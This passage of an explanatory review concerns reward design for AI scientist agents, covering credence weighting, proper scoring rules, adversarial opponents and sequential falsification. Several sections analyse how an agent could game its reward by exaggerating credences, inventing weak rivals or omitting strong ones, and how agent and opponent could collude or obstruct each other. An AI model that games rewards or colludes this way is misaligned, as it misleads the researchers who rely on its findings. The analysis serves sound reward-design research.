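Someone still has to decide that S deserves a credence of 1%. The agent is the easiest source of that number, but it gains from exaggerating it. By the earlier calculations, B overtakes A once the agent states a credence in S above about 2%.

Rewarding the agent for actual results leaves more room for error. Under the realised reward that Kriz and colleagues analyse, the agent would have to overstate its credence in S to about 10% before B earned more reward than A on average. Refuting a rival that had little credence then earns little, whereas an expected gain also includes the large reward for the unlikely case in which S is true. But the realised reward can only be used when the training software knows the true hypothesis, as it does in a guessing game.

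In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) recorded the credences an agent gave its own hypotheses. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is a set of software tools that keeps a permanent log for each hypothesis. The agent states a starting credence with a reason, and can change it only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported when its credence is 0.8 or above, and refuted when it is 0.2 or below. The agent worked on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors, and why.

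The average starting credence depended on where the hypothesis came from:

| Origin of the hypothesis | Average starting credence |
|---|---|
| Proposed from scratch | 0.35 |
| Inspired by an earlier hypothesis | 0.56 |
| Refinement of an earlier hypothesis | 0.70 |
| Merger of several hypotheses | 0.81 |

This order makes sense, because refinements and mergers build on hypotheses that the agent has already tested. But starting credences would have been a rough guide for weighting, because they largely overlapped between hypotheses that ended up supported, refuted or shelved. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say this could mean either that the agent gave high credence only to hypotheses that deserved it, or that it didn't test its favourites severely enough. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because the agent also judged for itself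 whether its evidence was trustworthy.

The protocol treats each credence separately and doesn't require the credences of competing hypotheses to add up to 1. If H1, H2 and S all started at the average credence of 0.35 and software then rescaled them, each would get a third, and B would earn 0.841 bits again. The agent might well have given a hypothesis as implausible as S a much lower credence, but the study didn't test that. In Yu and colleagues' system, the credences do add up to 1, but a language model still assigns them after reading which past experiments support or conflict with each hypothesis.

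Without such tools, an agent may not state credences at all. Takahara and Mizoguchi gave a comparison agent the same language model and research goal but had it plan its work in the usual way. It spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what turns out to be true. It is strictly proper if the forecaster can expect the most by stating exactly what it believes. The Brier rule is a common example. If the forecaster states p, the reward is 1 − (p − θ)², where θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. For a forecaster who really believes the probability is q, the expected reward is:

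1 − q × (1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is zero when p equals q.

Adding this rule to a discrimination reward may not be enough to keep the agent honest. If the agent believes S has a probability of 0.01 but states 0.05, it expects to lose only 0.04² = 0.0016 under the Brier rule, while its best EIG rises from 0.12 to 0.24 bits. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores the agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, it expects to lose 0.036 bits, still much less than the gain in EIG. Using two models is safer. One is rewarded only for accuracy and supplies the credences, and the other chooses experiments.

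*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can do the first job. The researchers built about 96,000 test cases from published data on drugs, cancer cells and human genetics. In each case, a model read up to 16 related results and gave the probability that a hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which they withheld from the model.

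Half of the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always said 0.5 would have an average squared error of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not do significantly better than that. They gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were generally too low. Training a smaller open model with strictly proper scoring rules reduced the best version's error to 0.177. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. An estimator trained on genetics may therefore rank rivals in chemistry poorly.

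Better credences also helped choose experiments. When software calculated the EIG from a trained model's probabilities, the first experiment gained 0.155 bits on average. Models that picked an experiment directly gained at most 0.062 bits, and random choice gained 0.023 bits. The trained model did no better than the others when it picked directly, so the benefit came from combining its probabilities with the EIG formula. Igoe and colleagues measured all these gains with another version of their trained model, and this choice may have favoured their method somewhat.

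These results are less useful for weak rivals because they come from a half-and-half mixture. A model can do well on that mixture even if it can't tell a 1% hypothesis from a 3% one, and B overtakes A between 1% and 3%.

Scoring rules also work only if we eventually learn whether a hypothesis is true. An overnight culture refutes S, but we may not learn the truth about H1 and H2 for years, and we may never learn it for theories about the first instants of the universe. Designers could instead score forecasts of experimental results, which always become known. But H1 and H2 make the same prediction for B, so a forecaster's score on B doesn't depend on how it divides its credence between them.

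### An estimator with no stake in the answer

In *AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a more complete separation. One neural network would estimate the probability of each theory given all the data, and would have no goals and run no experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea under the name Scientist AI. The system assigns probabilities to theories, and a separate generator proposes experiments with a large expected information gain about those theories. People can then run the experiments and add the results to the data.

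In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests making a theory's prior credence proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to write it down. Ten extra bits then cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. This penalizes elaborate weak rivals, but S, "the yeast cannot live on sugar", is very short. The evidence does count against S, since laboratories have grown yeast on sugar countless times. An estimator that took this evidence into account would give S almost no credence, so B would earn almost no reward.

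*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to approximate such a distribution with a GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to produce candidates in proportion to a score. If the score is prior times likelihood, a theory with a probability of 1% should turn up about once in a hundred samples, so the samples need no separate weighting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

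*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train the estimator so that it has no incentive to slant its answers. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so it would gain nothing from making B look attractive. The training data also mark most written sources as claims somebody made, not as facts. If an agent wrote a persuasive essay in favour of S, the estimator should learn only that an agent wrote it.

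Honesty in this sense doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bengio and colleagues note that the estimates can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or too little computing power. They also say what the step that labels the sources must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. The part that proposes experiments is trained to find large information gains, so it may also find experiments whose value the estimator overestimates.

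### Surprise and out-of-date beliefs

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies the principle behind credence weighting without a list of rivals. The system looks for surprising findings in existing datasets by having a language model propose a hypothesis and test it by writing and running code. It prompts the model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, before and after the model sees the result. It then turns each set of answers into a probability distribution and gives a reward if the average belief crosses 0.5.

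Suppose the software asks the model ten times before the result and ten times after. If the model answers yes twice before and ten times after, its average belief rises from 0.25 to 0.59 and the system earns a reward. (The second figure is below 1 because the calculation starts from an even prior and pools both sets of answers.) For S, the model would presumably answer no all twenty times, so its average belief would fall from 0.08 to 0.05 and the system would earn nothing.

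Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and people with science degrees were surprised by about two-thirds of them. When the reward instead came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, people were surprised by only 11%. Measuring how a model's beliefs change seems to work better than asking it whether its findings are surprising.

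However, the model's prior beliefs didn't reflect what the system had already found. If one analysis showed that a fish species grows faster in warm lakes, a slightly different version of the claim could also count as a surprise. In their 2026 follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. The number of surprises fell by 37.5%, and the researchers judged those surprises spurious. The 37.5% is a net figure, since 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared.

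A list of weighted rivals can go wrong in the same way. After one positive result in B, the credence in S should fall to about 0.01%. If the estimator isn't given that result and assigns S 1% again, the agent earns another 0.06 bits each time it repeats B.

When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the beliefs behind the reward but changed nothing else, the system found about as many genuine surprises as before. The number rose by about 31% when they also removed duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had settled, and favoured ones unlike those already tested. Good credences can keep the agent from being rewarded for an uninformative test, but it still needs a way to come up with better hypotheses.

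### Credences from experts

A panel of scientists would know more than most agents about which rivals are serious, and its members need not share in the agent's reward. But experts also need to see the latest results. Agarwal and colleagues asked specialists in neuroscience and social science about 50 hypotheses in each field, and showed them the five most similar earlier findings. The specialists changed their beliefs in about half the cases. They judged the earlier findings informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so these might not be real surprises.

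The experts would have to revise their credences after every important experiment, which is slow. A panel is more practical for checking a sample of an automated estimator's credences.

### Do low weights starve true long shots?

The main objection to credence weighting is that some true theories look improbable at first. Suppose L is a serious but unpopular explanation of caffeine resistance, with a credence of 1%. Even a perfect test of L can earn only 0.081 bits, so the agent prefers A. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their method, which may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look when stronger or conflicting evidence arrives.

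Low weight delays a test of L but doesn't rule it out. After three positive results in A, another run of A is worth 0.03 bits, and the perfect test of L becomes the better choice. L's credence can also rise quickly, since a single result that is 99 times as probable under L as under the other hypotheses would raise it from 1% to 50%.

But S would get the same treatment if it also had a credence of 1%. The formula can favour L over S only if the estimator gives S a far lower credence, perhaps one in a million. The estimator must therefore be accurate at very low credences, which is hard to check. Of a thousand hypotheses with a credence of 1%, about ten should be true, so a test would need hundreds of improbable hypotheses already known to be true or false.

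Giving every new rival a minimum credence of 1% would protect L, but it would also protect S, and ten such rivals would bring back the 0.47 bits. Designers could instead keep the weights unchanged and reserve a fixed share of the experiments, say one in ten, for testing improbable hypotheses that people choose. The agent would earn no discrimination reward for those experiments, so it would have no reason to invent hypotheses for them.

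## The view that an opponent should write the strongest rivals

Credence weighting limits what an agent can earn by adding a weak rival, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaving out a strong one. In the yeast example, an agent that omits H2 can report near certainty about H1 after a test that couldn't tell the two apart. A third response has a separate party, the opponent, write the rivals and rewards it when its rival survives the agent's experiments. The opponent would gain little from S, the hypothesis that the yeast cannot live on sugar, because an overnight culture refutes it. H2 is far more likely to survive, so the opponent has a reason to propose it even though the agent would rather leave it out.

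### Adversarial collaboration between scientists

Scientists who disagree sometimes do something similar in an adversarial collaboration, where supporters of competing theories design an experiment together and record what each side expects before anyone collects data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed this to replace the usual exchange of critiques and replies in journals. He tried it in a 1998 dispute about regret. In 2001 he tried it again with Ralph Hertwig, in a dispute about errors in judging probability that Barbara Mellers arbitrated. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already designed experiments together in 1988 to settle a disagreement about goal setting.

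A much larger example is the Cogitate project, which tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it through a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain.

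*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results appeared. Supporters of both theories endorsed the predictions. The plan stated in advance which results would count for or against each theory, and which negative results might only reflect the limits of the equipment. Laboratories with no stake in either theory would do the experiments.

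Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported results from 256 people. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time while scanners or electrodes recorded their brain activity.

| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
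|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex does | The back of the brain does, and prefrontal signals add nothing | Both held its category, but only the back reliably held its orientation; prefrontal signals added nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts; 25 of 657 at the back tracked the image's duration |
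| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and image-specific areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The planned measure supported neither theory; another found the prefrontal link, but only a brief link at the back |

Both theories had some success, but both failed on points their supporters had agreed were important. The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) recounts. Ferrante and colleagues had expected something like this. The experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity should occur, so theorists could change those claims and keep the mathematical core of their theory, much as Lakatos described. The two camps are still working together, and leading supporters of both theories helped write *Protocol for testing global neuronal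 workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which plans tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice.

Cogitate suggests that committed opponents can agree on demanding tests, and neither theory it tested was a weak rival. It also suggests that the opponent's reward shouldn't depend on a final verdict, because there may never be one.

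### Scoring by the closest rival

An opponent's work has little effect if the score lets the agent ignore a strong rival and collect its reward from a weak one. Suppose the agent favours H1. For each rival R, software can calculate the expected log-likelihood ratio if H1 is true. This is KL(H1, R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Box and Hill used to measure how far apart two predictions are. The score then counts only the rival that is hardest to separate from H1:

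score(x) = min over R of KL(H1, R)

(T-optimality uses the same principle with squared differences, and also lets the rival refit its parameters.)

In experiment A, the noisy test, the divergence is 0.489 bits for H2 and 0.119 bits for S. In experiment B, the sugar test, it is zero for H2 and 6.50 bits for S.

| Rivals listed against H1 | How the score combines them | Experiment A, in bits | Experiment B, in bits |
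|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | Only one rival | 0.489 | 0 |
| H2 and S | Sum | 0.61 | 6.50 |
| H2 and S | Smallest | 0.119 | 0 |
| S | Only one rival | 0.119 | 6.50 |

When the score is the sum of the differences, adding S makes the useless test score about ten times as high as the useful one. The agent gains nothing by inventing S if the score is the smallest difference instead, because adding a rival can never raise the minimum.

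As with T-optimality, the agent can still gain by leaving H2 out, because B's score then rises from 0 to 6.50. Scoring by the closest rival therefore removes the agent's incentive to invent rivals but gives it an incentive to omit them. An opponent can prevent this by putting H2 back on the list, which returns B's score to zero whatever else the agent has written.

S has a small drawback. Over a series of experiments, the software would add up the evidence against each rival. Twenty runs of A should put H2 9.8 bits behind H1 but S only 2.4 bits behind, because S makes a vague prediction about A. Nineteen runs of A and one of B should put H2 9.3 bits behind and S 8.8 bits behind, which leaves the closest rival further behind. The agent would therefore use about one run in twenty on a question that biologists have already answered, unless the software also counts old evidence.

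### AI systems that include an opponent

Several AI systems have language models argue for competing hypotheses. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) applies this approach to three established theories of how people sort things into categories. Agents represented the theories and proposed experiments to distinguish between them, and software picked the proposal with the highest expected information gain (EIG). The data came from a simulation of one of the theories, so the researchers knew which theory was correct.

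Without noise, the system always identified the right theory. When more than a tenth of the responses were random, it could no longer identify RULEX, the theory that people learn a simple rule and then memorise the exceptions, though it still identified one of the other two theories whenever that theory was right. The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the computer models for all three theories, and Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that it favoured the other two. This suggests that a true theory can lose because its advocate states it badly.

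An overlapping team then built AutoCog, which Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, tested on people. The participants chose between two products, using ratings from experts whose reliability they knew. AutoCog always has two competing theories, each written as a program that predicts these choices, and it repeats the following cycle:

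1. An agent for each theory proposes an experiment in which its own theory should do better, and a statistic to measure the advantage.
2. Software simulates both theories to check that the statistic would separate them with 25 participants. If no proposal passes after several attempts, the last one goes ahead anyway.
3. The system recruits 25 people online for each of the two experiments.
4. Software compares both theories with all the results so far, including results from experiments that the other side proposed, and a language model judges which theory did worse.
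5. A language model revises or replaces the weaker theory, and software keeps the version that best fits the accumulated results.

The last two steps make it hard for a weak rival to survive. In a run with yes-or-no ratings, the best theory's average squared error in predicting the share of people who chose each product fell from 0.093 after one cycle to 0.0097 after five. On data from an older study by other researchers, its error was 0.038, against 0.054 for the best of three established theories.

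A second run used ratings on a scale and produced the new claim that a difference between two ratings matters less when both are high. In a follow-up study with predictions fixed in advance, people chose an advantage at the low end of the scale over an equal one at the high end 58% of the time. A further test of the same idea found an effect of only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

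A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays every role in AutoCog under different prompts, so the opponents are not independent. Jagadish and colleagues tested whether telling the agents to take sides helps. They replaced the advocates with a neutral designer and ran each version three times on each of three simulated strategies. The neutral designer's experiments separated the theories about as well as the advocates' did, and the final theories were about equally good for two of the strategies. The third strategy was to keep repeating the same choice. The version with advocates found it in all three runs, while the neutral version never did. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that advocacy helps. Having two serious theories to compare may matter more.

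*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) gives one of its five language-model roles, the contrarian, the job of disagreeing. Its prompt instructs it to contradict at least one well-regarded hypothesis in every round and to set its probabilities against the apparent consensus. The prompt also warns that "a peaked posterior is suspicious for a contrarian", so the role should spread its credence over several alternatives. A hypothesis as weak as S could satisfy these instructions, because they don't require the alternatives to fit the data.

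In most of the main experiments, every role used Gemini. In one set, two roles used Gemini and three used a Llama model, which could have made the contrarian somewhat more independent. But all the roles shared a store of earlier hypotheses and criteria for judging them. The software also includes a court with a proponent, a critic and a judge, but no reported run used it.

Shetty and Braga-Neto compared the team with a single agent told to attack its own hypothesis with the strongest alternative it could construct. The task was to discover an invented force law, scored on four levels. In all eight pairs of runs, the team reached the third level and the single agent only the first. The gap disappeared when the researchers rescored the answers by how well each proposed formula fitted data the agents hadn't seen. Neither comparison isolates the contrarian's contribution.

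*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Co-Scientist makes hypotheses compete in debates. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo scale used in chess. A language model stages a debate between two hypotheses and picks a winner, whose rating rises. The system pairs similar hypotheses more often, so a promising one has to beat its close competitors. S's rating would probably fall quickly in such a tournament. But the debates rank hypotheses by argument and don't measure whether an experiment could separate the leaders.

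All of Co-Scientist's agents in the study, including the judge of the debates, were Gemini 2.0 models with different prompts. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. They also had experts blindly rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if all four were equally good.

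*URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) also includes a critic and a "competitor" that argues for a different approach. Both are prompted roles within one agent, and the tests didn't measure what the competitor added.

None of these systems trains its opponent to earn a reward. They show that language models can act as opponents, but not how an opponent would behave if it were rewarded when its rival hypotheses survived.

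### Rivals that copy the favoured theory

An opponent with such a reward could copy H1 and change one prediction that nobody is likely to test. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known hypothesis of this kind in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".

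In the yeast example, let G be the hypothesis that H1 is right except in yeast grown at exactly 31.7°C. At any other temperature, G and H1 make identical predictions, so the smallest difference is zero. A and B then both score zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the useful one. If the agent tests yeast at 31.7°C, the opponent can move the exception to 31.8°C.

Testing rivals on data that the opponent hasn't seen would eliminate S and any rival tailored to fit known results. It wouldn't eliminate G, which predicts the new data as well as H1 does. AutoCog has this weakness because it requires theories to fit all the experiments so far but doesn't score simplicity directly. Jagadish and colleagues argue, however, that having to fit so many experiments indirectly favours simple theories.

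A complexity penalty works better against G because the exception makes G longer to state. To combine the penalty with existing evidence, the software can give H1 a lead over each rival, measured in bits. If H2 is as simple as H1 and fits the existing evidence equally well, H1's lead over it is zero. One earlier record of yeast growing on sugar gives H1 a 6.6-bit lead over S, and describing G's exception takes, say, 20 extra bits. The software then chooses the experiment expected to make H1's smallest lead as large as possible.

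| Rival | H1's lead now, in bits | Expected lead after A | Expected lead after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| S | 6.6 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| G | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Closest rival | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The agent runs A, and neither S nor G affects the choice. Adding a rival still can't raise a score. But the leads play the same role as credences, so the agent must not set them.

Goodman's example also shows a limit of complexity penalties, because a theory's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Suppose "grue" and "bleen" were basic words, with "bleen" meaning blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. "Green" would then need the longer definition. Designers would therefore have to fix the language before the opponent writes anything. The penalty also counts against theories that include true exceptions. Water, unlike most liquids, expands as it cools below about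 4°C, and a theory that includes this fact is longer than one that doesn't. A penalty of 20 bits delays acceptance of such a theory, though a few decisive results could overcome it.

Some rivals agree with the favoured theory in every experiment that the agent is allowed to run. Shetty and Braga-Neto found a case in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which language models try to discover the laws of simulated worlds. In two of its 11 public worlds, the grading rewarded models for describing a force with a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law, even though the two descriptions give exactly the same force. When models predicted accurately, their explanations failed the grade in all 15 results from these two worlds, compared with 5 of 9 from worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle every graded claim.

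They also prove that, under certain conditions, no score based on predictions for permitted experiments can separate such descriptions. Their software can sometimes detect the problem before the agent uses any of its budget, by checking whether a particular change to a theory's parameters would leave its predictions for all permitted experiments the same. A discrimination reward could use a similar check to treat indistinguishable rivals as one hypothesis, so that they don't reduce every score to zero.

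### Obstruction, collusion and shared blind spots

An opponent can also obstruct the agent with rivals whose predictions are very close to H1's. If H1 gives a positive result in A a probability of 0.7, a rival that gives it 0.65 would cut A's score to 0.008 bits. The opponent could add another such rival after every experiment. Designers could limit the number of rivals or penalize the opponent for each one that fails.

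They could also reward the opponent only when its rival predicts results better than H1. The opponent would get nothing for proposing G at ordinary temperatures, but it might also stop proposing H2. In an average run of A, H2 gains 0.489 bits on H1 if H2 is true and loses the same amount if H1 is true. An opponent that gives H2 a 30% chance would therefore expect to lose by proposing it, although the agent certainly ought to test an alternative that probable. A better rule might reward the opponent only when its rival survives an experiment that had a reasonable chance of refuting it.

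Counting only the closest rival would also make collusion harder. Suppose the list contains H2 and S, and the agent's reward is the sum of the differences. If the agent runs B, it earns 6.50 bits for separating H1 from S, and the opponent also earns its reward because H2 survives, even though B provides no evidence about caffeine. If only the closest rival counts, B earns the agent nothing, so the agent no longer gains from colluding in this way.

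The agent and the opponent could still agree to leave H2 out. The agent would then collect the 6.50 bits and the opponent would get nothing, so the opponent benefits only if they share their rewards, as they would if designers trained one model to maximise the total. If each side's gain is the other's loss, there is no joint gain to share. Having several opponents also helps, because a single honest one can restore H2 and return B's score to zero.

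Shared blind spots are harder to fix with incentives, since an opponent can't propose a rival that it doesn't think of. Suppose a model overlooks H2 in one attempt out of five. If the opponent is a second model with the same failure rate but unrelated blind spots, both will overlook H2 in only about one attempt out of 25. If the opponent is the same model with a different prompt, both may overlook it in nearly one attempt out of five.

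Outside evidence can partly compensate. AutoCog found four of six unusual simulated strategies within five cycles, although the other two needed up to 20. In Co-Scientist, the reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 when it worked from memory, and 2.38 when the same model could search the literature.

A human specialist or a model from another developer should have different blind spots from the agent, as the two camps in Cogitate presumably had from each other. Shetty and Braga-Neto used two model families in some runs but did not test what difference this made, and AutoCog's reported experiments used only Gemini. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same agent two opponents, one using the agent's own model with a different prompt and the other using an unrelated model, and counting how often each supplies a serious rival hypothesis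 that the agent left out.

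## The view that a hypothesis can be tested without naming rivals

Even an opponent from another developer may share some of the agent's blind spots. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two fields of natural science. The fourth response to weak rivals is to stop rewarding comparisons and instead reward the agent for putting a single hypothesis through a test that the hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Without a list of rivals, the agent has nowhere to add S, the hypothesis that the yeast cannot live on sugar.

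### Popper's risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper arrived at this view by comparing psychology with physics. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper concluded that such a theory could explain any behaviour. Adler's theory could say that a man who drowns a child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

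Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars seen near the sun during an eclipse would appear slightly out of place. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have failed. Popper therefore held that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone "unenlightened by the theory in question" would have expected a result that the theory rules out.

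By this standard, experiment B is a poor test of H1, because everyone expects yeast to grow on sugar whether or not H1 is true. Inventing S doesn't make the prediction riskier.

### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has given the idea a statistical form. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis H:

- **S1:** H agrees with the data.
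- **S2:** It is highly probable that "H would not have passed the test so well, were H false".

The probability in S2 is the severity of the test. It measures how thoroughly the test probed H and is not a credence in H.

In one of Mayo's examples, someone takes 100 readings to find out whether the mean temperature of a body of water is above 150°F. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 10 / √100 = 1 degree. The average is 152°F.

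The claim that the true mean is above 151 would be only just false if the mean were exactly 151. The observed average would then be one standard error too high, and 84% of samples of that size would give a lower average. For any true mean below 151, the percentage would be even higher, so the claim passes with a severity of 0.84.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity when the average is 152 |
|---|---|
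| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

The readings are good evidence that the mean is above 150 and poor evidence that it is above 153. But comparing two exact values can make 153 look well supported. An average of 152 is about 10^587 times as probable if the true mean is 153 as it is if the true mean is 100. An agent rewarded by the log-likelihood ratio would receive about 1,950 bits for this, although the result gives no reason to prefer 153 to 151. The reward is so large because 100 is a weak rival. Mayo uses the term "non-exhaustive contrastivism" for the mistake of treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis because one alternative among many fits much worse.

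Severity also depends on how the investigator found the hypothesis. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher checks 20 separate groups of patients, each with a 5% chance of showing a false benefit. At least one group will show a benefit 64% of the time, so a claim chosen this way has not passed a severe test. The likelihood ratio for the chosen group would be the same if the researcher had picked it in advance. Agents make this kind of search very easy, so Fa and Culjak (2026) propose in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail.

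### How POPPER works

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system of language-model agents called POPPER. It takes a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system) and repeats these steps:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable implication and a matching null hypothesis, which should be true if the main hypothesis is false. The agent sees the column names of the available datasets but not the data.
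2. A language model checks how strongly the null follows from the falsity of the main hypothesis, and discards the proposal if the link is weak.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true.
4. Software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. The system declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 10, and otherwise continues until it has used up its allotted tests.

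Null hypothesis tests try to refute the null hypothesis, not the one the researcher favours. Gelman (2014), in *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, calls this approach "confirmationist". A falsificationist would derive predictions from the favoured hypothesis and check whether they fail.

### Why multiplying e-values controls false positives

If an agent runs five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false positive, and stops at the first success, it will wrongly declare success 41% of the time. E-values prevent this. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

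An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that are at best fair if the null is true. Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout on the next bet. If all the nulls are true, the gambler's average wealth can't rise above one dollar, whichever bet comes next and whenever the gambler stops. So the gambler can reach ten dollars at most one time in ten, since otherwise the average would be above one dollar. A threshold of 10 therefore keeps the false-positive rate to at most 10%.

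Huang and colleagues use this conversion:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

Their published example fits κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.01 then becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. For ZAP70, the first test had a p-value of 1 and the second 0.0088, so the product was 0.5 × 5.33 = 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which took the product past 10. (The published total is 30.78, half of what the formula gives, as if the failed test had counted as a p-value of 1.)

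The guarantee holds only if every p-value is valid and every null hypothesis is true when the main hypothesis is false. It could also fail if a language model memorized a dataset during training and used it to choose tests that will succeed.

### Benchmark results and later work

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 86 published findings from a collection called DiscoveryBench and on 20 genes known to affect interleukin-2. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the data so that every null hypothesis was true. Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024.

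| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | True findings validated, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | True findings validated, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| ReAct, a general-purpose agent | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0% | 1.0% |

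POPPER kept its false-positive rate close to the 10% target and validated far more true findings than ReAct. But the result depended heavily on the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the false-positive rate on interleukin-2 was 78%.

Nine computational biologists also tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses each. Their error rates did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but with 18 tasks, only a very large difference could have been significant. POPPER worked 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

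Among 128 failed runs, the most common fault was a misread p-value (36%). In 17%, the test didn't follow from the main hypothesis. In one false positive, the design agent proposed checking whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits linked to interleukin-2, but the execution agent only checked whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself.

Later work has concentrated on the statistics. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data, scored on both the p-value and the conclusion, and trains an open model to do such tasks. In one example, GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data but still used a method sensitive to them, and so reported a false discovery. *E-valuator* (2025) instead uses sequential testing to make the software that checks agents' work more reliable.

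Most validated hypotheses can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. If only one hypothesis in ten were true, 56% of the hypotheses POPPER validated would be false, given its error rates on interleukin-2. Credences therefore still matter when someone decides what to believe.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The main objection to this view is that S2 requires the probability of a result if H is false. "H is false" isn't a definite hypothesis. It covers every other possible explanation, and philosophers call this collection the catch-all. For a Bayesian, the probability that it gives to a result is a weighted average:

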